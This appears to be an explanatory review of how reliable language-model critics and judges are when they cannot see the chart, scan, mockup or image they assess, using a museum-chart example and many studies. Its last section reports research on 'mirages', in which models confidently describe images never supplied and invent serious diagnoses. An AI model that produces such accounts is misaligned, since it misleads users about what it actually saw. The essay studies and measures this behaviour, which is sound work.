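# How reliable language-model critique is when the model cannot access the material it judges

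## What a critic of a description can and cannot see

Language models now write a good deal of feedback on texts that describe something else, such as photo captions, document summaries and radiology reports. The quality of such a text depends partly on how well it matches the material it describes, which the model often does not have. The model can still write fluent feedback, but how reliable that feedback is depends on what the model received and what kind of fault it claims to have found.

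Suppose that a user pastes this paragraph into a chat and asks whether it is a good description of a bar chart:

> The chart shows how many people visited a city's four museums in 2025. The history museum came first with 420,000 visitors, followed by the art museum with 310,000, the science museum with 180,000 and the maritime museum with 90,000. Together the four museums drew 1.1 million people.

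The user does not attach the chart, so the model cannot know that the science museum's bar reaches 280,000 or that, according to a note under the maritime museum's bar, the building opened only in July.

The chart is the source, the paragraph is the description, and the feedback is the critique. A model that writes feedback is a critic, and a model that gives a score or picks the better of two answers is a judge. The paragraph can misreport the chart, and the critique can independently misreport the paragraph's faults.

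### Four conditions of access

In the museum case the critic is blind, meaning that it has only the description and the user's request. A sighted critic also has the source. When the source is a chart, the critic must be a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. A critic with the chart can check the science museum's bar, but it won't necessarily do so.

A middle case is the stand-in, a text that the critic receives in place of the source. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced the vision-language model LLaVA, used one early on. Its judge was a text-only version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The judge received a question about an image, a written description of the image and two models' answers, and scored each answer from 1 to 10. In one of the paper's two tests, the description consisted of captions and bounding boxes, which are coordinates that mark where each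 object is in the image.

How much a stand-in helps a critic depends on what it contains. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives its judge captions of at most twelve words, which name the image type and main subject and deliberately omit any finding or diagnosis. With such a caption, the judge can catch an answer that describes a chest scan when the image was blank. For the museum chart, the caption might read "bar chart of museum visitors", which would not help the judge detect the wrong figure.

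In the remaining condition, the critic hears from others who have seen the source. For example, two assistants might have the museum chart, one arguing that the paragraph is accurate and the other that it is not, while the critic has only their arguments. Unlike a stand-in, the assistants may have an interest in the verdict and choose what to mention accordingly. But the critic can compare their accounts and, in some arrangements, question the assistants.

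Under any of these conditions, a remark is grounded if it is based on something in the critic's actual input. Being grounded is different from being true. If a blind critic says that the science museum's bar has been misread, it is right only by chance, because nothing in its input supports the remark.

### Three kinds of remark

A critic can tell from the text alone that a sentence is unclear, that two sentences contradict each other or that a sum is wrong. The four figures in the museum paragraph add up to 1,000,000, which is 100,000 short of the stated total, so a critic can be certain that the paragraph contains an error even without seeing the chart. But it needs the chart to tell which number is wrong. The obvious fix, changing the total to 1.0 million, would make the paragraph worse, because the total is right and the science museum's figure is 100,000 too low.

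Other remarks rest on general knowledge. If the paragraph had given the maritime museum 90 million visitors, a critic could reasonably object that no city museum draws that many. But general knowledge only shows how likely a figure is. Surprising figures are sometimes correct, and wrong figures often look ordinary. A figure of 180,000 visitors to a science museum, for example, does not look odd. *MatplotAlt* (2025), a paper on a software library that writes descriptions of charts for blind readers, similarly distinguishes nonsense, which disrupts the text, from hallucinated explanations or chart features, which tend to fit smoothly into the surrounding text.

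A critic needs the source to judge whether a description is accurate and whether it omits anything important. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) separates these judgements from judgements of wording in its scoring scheme for human raters. Raters compare a caption with the image and give it one to five points for precision, which is how accurate it is, and one to five for recall, which is how much of the image's important content it covers. They then deduct points for wording problems such as poor fluency, which they assess without regard to the image. One example uses a photograph of an otter with two frisbees. The caption "there is something on something" earns 5 for precision and 1 for recall, an average of 3. A caption that mistakes the otter for a dog but gets the beach and the two coloured frisbees right earns 3 for precision and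 5 for recall, an average of 4. A critic that cannot see the photograph could still complain that the first caption is too vague to be useful, but it would have no way to discover that the second misidentifies the animal.

A blind critic can see that the museum paragraph does not mention the range of the vertical axis, but cannot tell whether this matters without seeing the chart. The paragraph's most damaging omission is the July opening. Leaving it out makes the maritime museum look half as popular as it may be, but a blind critic can at most ask whether the chart has any notes.

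*Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sorts errors in machine-written chart captions into seven categories. A critic who sees only the description cannot detect many of these errors. The table applies the categories to the museum case.

| Category of error | Example in the museum case | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 180,000 for a bar that reaches 280,000 | The chart |
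| Label | The art museum's figure under the science museum's name | The chart |
| Trend or comparison | The art museum ahead of the history museum | The chart, or the text if it also gives both figures |
| Magnitude | A "narrow" lead for a museum that is far ahead | The chart, or the text if it also gives both figures |
| Out of context | A sentence on ticket prices, which the chart does not cover | The chart |
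| Nonsense | A string of broken symbols | The text |
| Grammar | "The museum have" | The text |

Huang and colleagues do not count grammar mistakes as factual errors. General knowledge is also not always enough to identify the errors they call out-of-context. A sentence about ticket prices may be true of the city and still be an error because the chart contains nothing about prices.

*Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021) sorts the content of chart descriptions into four levels and lists what a writer or a program needs to produce each. A critic needs much the same to check them. Axis labels and chart type require the image or the specification from which software drew it. Averages, extremes and comparisons between points require that specification or the underlying data. Overall patterns require seeing the chart and having common knowledge, and explanations require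 knowledge of the subject. A table of the four visitor counts would therefore help a critic check the ranking of the museums but would be of little use for checking a remark about how the chart looks. If the paragraph attributed the science museum's low figure to building work, even a critic who could see the chart would need another source to check that.

Instructions to judges often mix these kinds of remark. A common one asks for an overall verdict based on accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that only accuracy requires the image, and that a judge can assess the other four from the answers alone. A judge that cannot see the image can therefore return a score that looks complete without having any evidence about accuracy. The captioning metric *VELA* (2025) uses separate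 instructions instead. Its fluency prompt tells the model to ignore relevance, and its relevance prompt tells the model to consider only how well the caption matches the image.

### How researchers measure reliability

The most common test is agreement with human choices. People look at a source and two competing answers and pick the better one, and the judge then picks from the same pair. Zou and colleagues write the judge's accuracy as

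Acc = E[ 1( f(Q, I, y_c, y_r) = y_c ) ]

where Q is the question, I the image, y_c the answer that people preferred, y_r the answer they rejected and f the judge's choice. The expression inside the brackets equals 1 when the judge picks y_c and 0 otherwise, and E takes the average over all pairs. A judge that agrees with people on 66 of 100 pairs has an accuracy of 66%.

A judge's score means little without the chance level, the score it would reach by guessing. With two options the chance level is 50%, and a judge that guesses on 100 pairs will still get 55 or more right almost one time in five. A simple rule can score higher than guessing. If people preferred the longer description in 65 of 100 pairs, always choosing the longer one would score 65% without reading either. When a judge instead labels single descriptions as right or wrong, and 80 of 100 are faulty, it can be correct 80% of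 the time by calling every one faulty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore describes a judge by two rates, which researchers estimate on items that both people and the judge have labelled. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A judge that calls every description faulty has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

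When judges give scores, researchers compute the correlation with human scores. *Vision Language Model-based Caption Evaluation Method Leveraging Visual Context Extraction* (2024), for example, has a model rate from 0 to 100 how appropriate a caption is for its image. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, Spearman's does the same for ranks, and Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair. If people rank four descriptions 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. A constant error doesn't change any of the three coefficients, so a judge that scores every description 20 points too high can still have a perfect correlation with human scores.

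Neither test examines what a critique claims. To do that, researchers break the critique into separate points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, counts each criticism of one specific aspect of a paper as a point. In *The Critique of Critique*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) split critiques into still smaller pieces of information and compare them with a reference critique, an ideal critique of the same answer. A critique's precision is the share of its points that are factual, and its recall is the share of the reference critique's points that it covers. Kasai and colleagues use the same terms in their captioning scheme, but to rate the description itself rather than feedback on it.

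A blind critique of the museum paragraph might contain four points:

- the figures do not add up to the total (right)
- the total should be 1.0 million (wrong)
- the vertical axis starts above zero (wrong: it starts at zero)
- the paragraph does not name the origin of its numbers (right)

The blind critique's precision is 2/4, or 50%. A reference critique by someone with the chart would list the mismatch, the misread bar and the missing note about July. The blind critique includes one of these three, so its recall is 1/3, or 33%. The F1 score, which Sun and colleagues use to combine precision and recall, is 2 × 0.50 × 0.33 / (0.50 + 0.33), or 0.40.

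The recall figure depends heavily on who wrote the reference. A reference critic without the chart might list only the mismatch, and the same blind critique would then have a recall of 100%. A critic can also raise precision with remarks that fit any text, such as a request for more detail. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) handles this by rating correctness, the proportion of a critique that is correct, separately from strength. Under its guidelines, raters should not give high strength to very generic points and should prefer an argument that a claim is false over a complaint that it lacks support. A blind critic of a description can often complain that a claim lacks support but can seldom argue that it is false.

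*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) calls a judge calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a critic attaches "90% sure" to 20 remarks and only 12 (60%) are correct, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Research on judges has mostly dealt with agreement, ranking and various biases, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes, and treats confidence as a separate measurement problem. Calibration may be the more useful measure for a blind critic. A critic that is certain of the sum but openly unsure about the bars gives the user a reason to check the chart, even if it finds no more errors than an overconfident critic. A test that forces a choice between two answers cannot measure this benefit because it does not allow abstention, which means declining to judge or pointing out that the chart is missing.

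### Where blind critique occurs

Some blind critique is accidental, as when an upload fails or a model never opens the link in a request. Some is done for convenience. Most studies that use language models to score published journal articles supply only titles and abstracts, according to *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026). Much blind critique is deliberate. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, grades each answer without the picture, using the question, a reference answer written by a person and a list of criteria that a correct answer must meet. *Loud and Clear* (2026), which tests questions about documents with visual content, likewise gives its judge the question, the reference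 answer and the model's answer as text, without the document images.

This is a much better position than the museum critic's. The person who wrote the reference answer had seen the source, and the question limits what the judge has to check. Guo and colleagues also admitted a question only after three reviewers besides its author had approved it. The arrangement is weaker for open-ended descriptions, where no short reference can cover everything a reader might need. *RadMatch* (2026) compares the findings in a machine-written radiology report with those in a reference report and labels each one correct, partial, incorrect, missing or spurious. A finding counts as missing only if the reference report includes it, so when both reports leave out the same finding, comparing them gives no evidence that anyone overlooked it, as *RadRef* (2026) observes. *RadRef* also points out that in hospitals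 the radiologist's report is what the system has to draft, so no reference exists when someone needs to know whether the draft is sound.

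## What can be found from the description alone

The sentence "The science museum drew 280,000 visitors" is true if the museum's bar in the chart reaches 280,000 and false if it reaches 180,000. A blind critic receives the same sentence in both cases, so it gives the same verdict and is wrong in one of them. This limits the accuracy of every blind critic, however capable the model is.

### The limit on accuracy

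Let D be a description, and let P(true | D) be the share of cases in which a description with exactly this wording is accurate. Suppose that a blind critic accepts D with probability q and rejects it otherwise. It is right when it accepts an accurate description or rejects an inaccurate one, so its chance of being right is

q · P(true | D) + (1 − q) · (1 − P(true | D))

This is a weighted average of P(true | D) and 1 − P(true | D), so it can't be greater than the larger of the two. Taking the average over all descriptions gives the limit:

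Acc ≤ E_D[ max( P(true | D), 1 − P(true | D) ) ]

A critic reaches the limit if it has the correct odds for each text and always gives the more likely verdict. A better model can come closer to the limit but cannot exceed it.

Suppose that 30 of 100 descriptions are wrong. In 12 of the 30, the text itself reveals the error, for instance through a sum that doesn't work. The other 18 read just like the 70 accurate ones. The best a critic that sees only the descriptions can do is reject the 12 and accept the other 88. It is right about 82 of the 100 descriptions (12 + 70), but it finds only 12 of the 30 wrong ones, or 40%. A critic that accepted everything without reading it would be 70% accurate.

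The critic can find more of the wrong descriptions only by rejecting accurate ones as well. If it also rejects half of the 88 at random, it will on average catch 9 of the 18 hidden errors, which brings its total to 21 of the 30 wrong descriptions. But 35 of its 56 rejections will be of accurate descriptions, and its accuracy will fall to 56%. A critic under pressure to find a fault in every description is right 30% of the time. That figure overstates its reliability, because it counts a critique as right whenever the description has any fault at all. For the 18 hidden errors, the critic has to guess what the fault is and will usually name the wrong one.

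The limit applies to critics that must give a verdict every time. If the critic may abstain, it can reject the 12, say that it cannot judge the other 88 without the source, and never be wrong.

The limit also depends on the collection of descriptions, and a tester can choose a collection that makes it very low. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) does this with groups of four test items. Each group combines two real reports with two sets of scores that an image classifier produced from other patients' X-rays. The scores show how strongly the classifier rated the evidence for each of nine findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Every report appears once with scores that agree with it and once with scores that contradict it, so P(true | D) is one half for every report, and a critic that has only the report cannot score above 50%. On 131 such groups,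 a small language model that Cheng and colleagues trained for the task judged 98.5% of the pairs correctly when given both report and scores. Without that training, the same model stayed near 50% even with both inputs. The correct answers came from automatic labels and score thresholds, so these figures measure agreement between report and scores, not clinical accuracy.

In an earlier version of the test, Cheng and colleagues inserted errors into the reports, and a model that received only the report scored well. A critic without the source can notice an inserted error if it clashes with another sentence or reads oddly in context. An error that a writer makes by misreading the source may run consistently through the whole text. High scores on inserted errors therefore may not carry over to the mistakes that people and models make on their own. Most of the studies below use inserted errors.

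### Four planted errors in one paragraph

The museum paragraph can serve as a small test of this kind. Someone could correct it, so that the science museum has 280,000 visitors and the four figures add up to 1.1 million, and then make four copies with one new error in each.

One copy ends with the sentence "The art museum was the most popular of the four." This contradicts the figures, which put the history museum first, so a blind critic can be certain that something is wrong. It can also guess that the error is in the last sentence, since the figures match the stated total, but that guess relies on an assumption about how such mistakes usually happen.

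Another copy adds each museum's share of the visitors: 38%, 28%, 35% and 8%. These add up to 109%, which is too high to be explained by rounding. The critic can divide the science museum's 280,000 visitors by the total of 1.1 million and find that its share should be 25%. With that correction, the shares add up to 99% because of rounding.

In the copy with swapped bars, the science museum has 310,000 visitors and the art museum 280,000. The total is unchanged and the ranking matches the figures. A careful writer would produce the same text for a chart in which the science museum really was ahead, so nothing in the text reveals the error.

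For the last copy, suppose the chart has a fifth bar, for an open-air museum with 2.4 million visitors. The paragraph leaves it out and calls the others "the city's four museums." Each number and the total for the four are correct, but a reader never learns about the most striking thing in the chart.

A blind critic can thus detect the contradiction and the faulty percentages, but it cannot detect the swap or the missing outlier. As with the missing axis range, it can notice that the description doesn't mention unusual values. But the text is the same whether or not the chart has a fifth bar, so the remark "The description mentions no outliers" is true whether the description left one out or the chart had none.

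Sometimes the text shows that something is missing. If the paragraph mentioned five museums but gave figures for only four, a blind critic would know that one was missing. If it also gave a total for all five, the critic could work out the missing figure by subtraction, though not the museum's name.

### Radiology reports

Several large studies have examined text-only checking of radiology reports. These reports usually contain a findings section, which describes what the scan shows, and an impression, which gives the conclusion. The two sections overlap, so a critic that cannot see the scan can still compare them.

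In an early study, *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues (2024) inserted 150 errors into 100 of 200 reports and asked GPT-4 and six radiologists to find them. The errors included omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes, confusions of left and right, and other mistakes. GPT-4 found 82.7% of them. The two senior radiologists averaged 89.3%, with the better of them finding 94.7%, while the attending physicians and the residents both averaged 80.0%. Hall (2024), in *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?*, reports that GPT-4 was weaker on side confusion, catching 78% of these errors while senior radiologists caught 91% and residents 89%. A critic that cannot see the images can catch a swapped side only if another part of the report gives the correct one.

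*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that has since tested newer models on errors that occurred in practice. It used 95,582 Chinese reports of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans from one hospital. Two senior radiologists read the reports and found errors in 4.6% of them. Wang and colleagues tried five models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a sample of 10,000 reports and chose the most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3. On the full set, Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its flags were correct.

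Qwen3 did best on the most mechanical errors. It made almost no mistakes with wrong numbering, units and punctuation, and few with misused words. It also caught 93% of the contradictions between findings and impression, but a quarter of the errors it put in this category did not belong there. In a separate comparison on 300 faulty reports, it identified and correctly categorised 320 of 335 errors. Three radiologists with ten, six and three years of experience managed 223, 178 and 152. They also worked without the scans, so the comparison tests only proofreading.

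These impressive figures cover only errors that are visible in the text. Wang and colleagues defined all five error categories that way, and the two radiologists who set the correct answers had no access to the images. In this study, an "omission" is a finding that appears in one section of the report but not the other. If a radiologist overlooked a fracture, the report counted as free of error. In Cheng and colleagues' test, by contrast, an omission is a finding that the image classifier's score supports but the report denies or leaves out. In the worked example above, Wang and colleagues' study would measure how many of the 12 visible errors a model finds, but not how many of the other 18.

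The high score also deserves some caution because Qwen3 matched the two radiologists' final, joint verdict more closely than they had initially matched each other. Qwen3's F1 score against the joint verdict was 94%. Before the radiologists settled their differences, their agreement on which reports contained errors was 79%, on a measure that uses the same formula as F1. They worked without seeing the model's output, so it had no obvious way to influence their verdict.

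Because errors are rare in ordinary reports, false alarms are a bigger problem than tests with planted errors suggest. Half of the reports in Gertz and colleagues' study contained errors, while Wang and colleagues found an error rate of 4.6%. At that lower rate, a critic that catches 90% of faulty reports and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones would raise about 41 correct alarms and 95 false ones per 1,000 reports. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) tested a remedy on 1,000 consecutive reports. Compared with a single prompt, adding a step that extracts the relevant parts of the report and a final step meant to filter out false alarms more than doubled the share of flags that were correct.

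People also disagree about which flags are correct. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 200 reports that a specially trained model had flagged. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports (about 50%), and at least one did in 163 (about 82%), so the share of correct flags depends on whether one radiologist's confirmation is enough.

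Models that cannot access the material they judge can also miss errors that the text reveals. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) made four faulty versions of each of 256 reports, which gave 1,024 reports with one error each. The table shows the share of these that GPT-4.1 flagged.

| Planted error | Example | CT | MRI | X-ray |
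|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A lesion in the right frontal lobe moved to the left | 81.7% | 49.0% | 79.2% |
| Impossible finding | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 46.2% | 33.7% | 47.9% |
| Contradictory diagnosis | A stable cancer called progressive | 88.5% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | An urgent CT scan after a normal result | 72.1% | 79.8% | 85.4% |

Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, scored lower in all twelve cases. Both models did worst on impossible findings. Recognising these takes only medical knowledge, so the lack of a scan cannot explain the failures. Both models were more than a year old when the paper appeared, and they received a plain prompt without examples, so newer models or better instructions might improve the results.

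The models also had to name the type of error. When GPT-4.1 flagged a CT report with an impossible finding, it named the right type only 35% of the time. Its detection rate may therefore include flags raised for some other reason, since every report contained an error and any flag counted as a detection. The study also could not measure false alarms, because it included no error-free reports.

Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues did not compare the reports with the scans, but two reviews describe work that included images. *Clinical AI in Radiology* mentions a study in which models given both the X-ray and the report outperformed text-only systems on planted changes, such as inserted or deleted findings. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a checker for left–right errors that scored 97.4% using the text and 98.3% using the image as well. The gain is small, but the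 898 reports in the test had already been flagged, probably by text-based software. If so, the sample would have contained few errors that leave no trace in the text, which are the ones an image helps most to detect.

Some text-only results are worse than Wang and colleagues'. *CorBenchX* (2025) cites a study of 400 Chinese ultrasound reports containing 243 errors, in which the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 52.3% of the errors.

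### Interface designs as structured text

Mockups of phone apps offer a different test, because a program can convert a mockup into text that records almost everything in it. *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that does this for Figma, a popular design program. The text lists every button, label and picture with its position, size, colour and wording. GPT-4 received this text and a set of design guidelines, and reported where the design broke them. Its feedback was about the design itself, so the text was a stand-in, though a far more detailed one than a caption.

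Duan and colleagues had three designers check the feedback against 51 mockups and rate each suggestion. They judged 52% of the suggestions accurate, 19% partly accurate and 29% inaccurate, and considered 49% helpful or very helpful. The designers agreed only slightly in their ratings, which is common when people judge designs.

In a second test, twelve experts looked for problems in twelve of these mockups, with six experts on each. The experts and GPT-4 found 100 problems in total, of which 9 were found only by GPT-4, 62 only by the experts and 29 by both. GPT-4 thus found 38% of the problems, slightly more than the 34% that an average expert found but far less than the 91% that the experts found together. About 60% of GPT-4's reports were helpful, compared with 83% for an average expert.

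Several of GPT-4's mistakes came from the text format. The format records each element as a rectangle, and GPT-4 reported that two photos overlapped when only their invisible rectangles did. It also reported poor alignment when rectangles of different sizes were out of line but the pictures inside them looked centred. Eight of the problems that only the experts found required a close look at the finished screen. In one, a label on a graph of sleep times showed a sum of money. Another eleven required understanding what the whole screen was for. In one of these, a large photo on a payment page hid the payment details.

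GPT-4 was more reliable when the problem was in the wording. All twelve designers in a further study said it was good at finding problems with text, such as unclear labels, jargon and the heading "what kind of pet your Looking?". It also detected slight misalignments that people had missed, because its input included the exact coordinates.

The designers in that study revised three mockups with the tool's help and then ran it again. They rated 52% of its suggestions accurate before the changes and 39% after. One would expect this drop from a critic that keeps producing suggestions as the number of real problems falls, like the critic in the worked example that finds a fault in every description. An older model, GPT-3.5, overreported more. It reported 228 problems in the twelve mockups, of which Duan and colleagues considered 23 helpful, while GPT-4 reported 63, of which 38 were helpful. GPT-3.5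 often applied one guideline to every element of a type, for example by calling every piece of text hard to read.

Clear criteria made a large difference. When Duan and colleagues removed the guidelines and just asked GPT-4 to look for design issues of each kind, only 14 of the 50 problems it reported were helpful. A list of specific checks may also work better than a general request for criticism when the model sees only a description, though the study did not test this.

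### Advice on charts

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *How Good is ChatGPT in Giving Advice on Your Visualization Design?*, compared advice from a model that could not see the charts, a model that could, and people. They took 119 questions from VisGuides, an online forum about chart design, leaving out posts that did not describe the chart in enough detail. ChatGPT 3.5 answered from the text of the post alone. A year later the researchers gave the same questions to GPT-4 together with the images. They then rated these answers and the forum's replies from 1 to 5 on six scales.

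| Scale | ChatGPT 3.5, text only | GPT-4 with images | Forum replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every question asked | 4.92 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Stays on topic | 4.87 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| Breadth of ideas | 4.62 | 4.45 | 3.35 |
| Depth of explanation | 3.44 | 4.43 | 3.52 |
| Clarity | 4.93 | 4.97 | 4.30 |
| Easy to act on | 3.99 | 4.92 | 3.85 |

The blind model scored higher than the forum on four scales and matched it on depth and ease of action, but none of the scales measures whether the advice is correct. Kim and colleagues left accuracy out on purpose because they thought broader human judgements suited design questions better. A blind critic can score well on most of these scales by giving a clear, well-organised list of ideas that would suit many charts. ChatGPT 3.5 often did this, recommending labels and legends whatever the chart.

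In 32 of the questions, people asked about their chart's colours, usually without saying what the colours were. ChatGPT 3.5 could not know them, yet its ratings on these questions were not significantly different. Perhaps general advice about colour was enough for most of these people, or perhaps some answers were wrong for the chart in question and the ratings did not reflect this. The study cannot show which explanation is correct.

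The comparison does not show how much the images contributed to GPT-4's clear lead on depth and ease of action, because GPT-4 was also a newer and more capable model and the researchers did not run it without the images.

In the other part of the study, twelve people who make charts for work or study each described a chart of their own to ChatGPT in writing and also showed it on screen to one or two professors of visualisation. They rated the professors' advice as more accurate, more helpful and more reliable than ChatGPT's. One participant said the experts' feedback was "more grounded to the visualization at hand" because the experts could see the chart. Another noted that ChatGPT's understanding depended on how accurately the participants had described their charts.

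These participants knew their own charts and could notice advice that did not fit, so their ratings are better evidence about accuracy than the forum scores. But the ratings are still impressions, and nobody checked the individual remarks. The participants also knew which advice came from a professor, and they enjoyed the easier conversation, so some of their preference may have had nothing to do with who could see the chart.

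### Alt text and classroom descriptions

Alt text is the short description of an image that screen-reader software reads aloud to blind users. In *Can generative AI write contextual text descriptions?*, Abbott (2025) asked five models to write alt text for four photographs. The results include the kinds of error a critic would have to deal with, though he didn't test feedback on alt text.

In a photograph of a Statue of Liberty replica in Las Vegas, ChatGPT described a bird perched on the torch, probably because it mistook the sculpted flame for a bird. Gemini described the replica as the real statue. For a portrait of one person, Llama wrote of "two young Black men standing together." All three errors would look ordinary to a critic without the photographs. Birds perch on statues, and many photographs show two people.

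Other faults in the same texts are easy to find without the image. Abbott had asked for 10 to 20 words, but ChatGPT's description of the statue has 36. For the portrait, ChatGPT added that inclusive language "fosters dignity and belonging for all," an idea it took from a note about where the image would appear. Any critic can see that this does not describe a picture.

A critic can identify more possible omissions in a description when it is given the context in which the image will appear. For example, one photograph shows the building used as the characters' home in the television series *Friends*. "A red brick apartment building with fire escapes" may be a fair description of it, but on a fan site for the series it leaves out the reason for including the photograph. A critic with the web page's text but no image could flag that the building might be the one from the series, though it could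 not confirm this.

The same division applies when a student describes a chart or a picture as a writing exercise. A blind critic can help with grammar, vocabulary, the order of ideas and the use of evidence. It can also check whether the student followed instructions, such as comparing two groups or ending with an overall trend. But improving the language can make a factual mistake harder to notice. Suppose a student writes, "Visitors to the history museum raised to 420,000." A critic might correct "raised" to "rose." If the rest of the text shows that the chart covers only 2025, a careful critic can object that a chart of a single year cannot show a rise. If the text does not mention the period, the corrected sentence sounds better but may still be false.

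Blind feedback can therefore be sound and useful when the task is to improve the text itself. It is also fast, which matters when there are thousands of texts to read. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3 took about 6 seconds per report, while the radiologists took about a minute. Mistaken remarks may do little harm if the writer has the source and can dismiss them. Nine of the twelve designers who revised mockups with Duan and colleagues' tool said they would use it, despite its errors. Some worried that beginners might follow all of its advice.

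A text check could also make people look less carefully for other errors. Howard Forman, a radiologist at Yale, asked in an editorial on the GPT-4 study, which Hall quotes, whether radiologists would proofread less thoroughly after a model had checked the report. This would be most harmful for errors that can only be found by comparing the report with the scan, because a text-only model can't catch them.

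## Critique of material that was never supplied

Suppose the user with the museum paragraph asks whether it matches "the attached chart", but the chart failed to upload. A careful critic would reply that no chart has arrived. The model could instead reply that the science museum's bar does end just below the 200,000 gridline, and that the paragraph should mention the chart's blue colour scheme. It would have inferred the bar's height from the paragraph and invented the gridline and the colour. The real bar reaches 280,000, so the reply would falsely confirm a wrong figure.

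*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of answer a mirage. The model describes an image it never received, without expressing doubt or presenting the description as an assumption. The paper distinguishes this from an ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a task it has otherwise understood, such as an invented citation in an essay or an extra object in the description of a real photograph. In a mirage, the answer assumes a different task from the one the model was given. For example, a critic that misreads a bar in the museum chart has hallucinated, but one that reports the bar's height without having the chart has produced a mirage.

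A mirage can still be correct, for instance if the blind critic repeats the paragraph's ranking and reports that the history museum has the tallest bar.

### The Phantom-0 test

To measure how often models do this, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a test of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, tissue slides, circuit diagrams, handwritten notes and paintings. Every question assumes an image, as in "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but the researchers sent none and did not mention that it was missing. If a question also made sense without an image, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

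GPT-5 then read each answer and decided whether it mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. All other answers counted as mirages. The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Newer versions sometimes had a higher rate than older ones.

The rate rose further when the researchers added two sentences of a kind common in tests of vision-language models, telling the model that it was a helpful vision-language assistant and should base its statements on the visual evidence. Most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Such an instruction tends to improve accuracy when there is a real image, but here it seems to have led the models to assume that an image was present.

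The line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate sharply. Asadi and colleagues had noticed that the models' chat apps acknowledged missing images more often than the programming interfaces developers use. With this line in the prompt, though, the apps produced mirages at similar rates. A feedback tool could easily create the same situation if it automatically inserts the number of attachments and then fails to send the file.

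The reliability of these percentages depends on the automatic judge. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* used the same judging instructions with a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, and compared its verdicts with human labels on 420 answers. Human labels confirmed only 48% of its mirage verdicts. However, that test used blank and wrong images, and the instructions count an accurate description of a wrong image as a mirage. That mistake cannot happen in Phantom-0, which has no images. Phantom-0 may even undercount invented descriptions, because it excludes answers that express some doubt, such as "this is probably kidney tissue."

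### Invented diagnoses

In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis. The prompt stated that there was one attachment, but they never supplied an image. They repeated the request 200 times for each of five types of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), a brain MRI scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology image.

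The most frequent results included "normal" and a category for answers without a diagnosis, which combined empty answers, refusals and replies that pointed out the missing image. Diseases together were much more common than either. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that requires immediate treatment.

In these results, the invented content was skewed towards serious diagnoses. However, they come from one model and from a prompt that falsely claimed an attachment and demanded a diagnosis, so they do not show how often a patient whose upload failed would receive an alarming answer. A model critiquing a radiology report without the image might have the same bias and object that a normal report has missed a serious finding. Asadi and colleagues did not test this, and the critic would also have the report's wording, which could make it more likely to agree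 with the report instead.

### What changes when the model knows the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking a question without its image. In mirage mode, they sent the question as if the image were there. In guess mode, they added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. They tested GPT-5.1 in both modes on multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, which covered microscopy, medicine and 30 academic subjects.

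GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in guess mode, where it was told that the image was missing, than in mirage mode, where it was not. On the academic questions, it did better in mirage mode in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. This is surprising, because the model had less information in mirage mode.

The explanation Asadi and colleagues propose is that the model answers more conservatively when told that the image is missing, and relies on what is stated in the question, for example by ruling out unlikely options. In mirage mode, they suggest, it also uses patterns in the wording of benchmark questions that people cannot easily spot. Consistent with this, Gemini 3 Pro became more accurate without images when the prompt named the benchmark.

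The experiment leaves other explanations open. The extra sentences revealed that the image was missing, but they also asked for a guess and a written reason. They came after instructions that still told GPT-5.1 to answer from the image, so the model had to reconcile conflicting requests. Comparing them with other added sentences of similar length would help separate these effects. The researchers call their account of the mechanism inferential and recommend studying the models' internal workings to test it.

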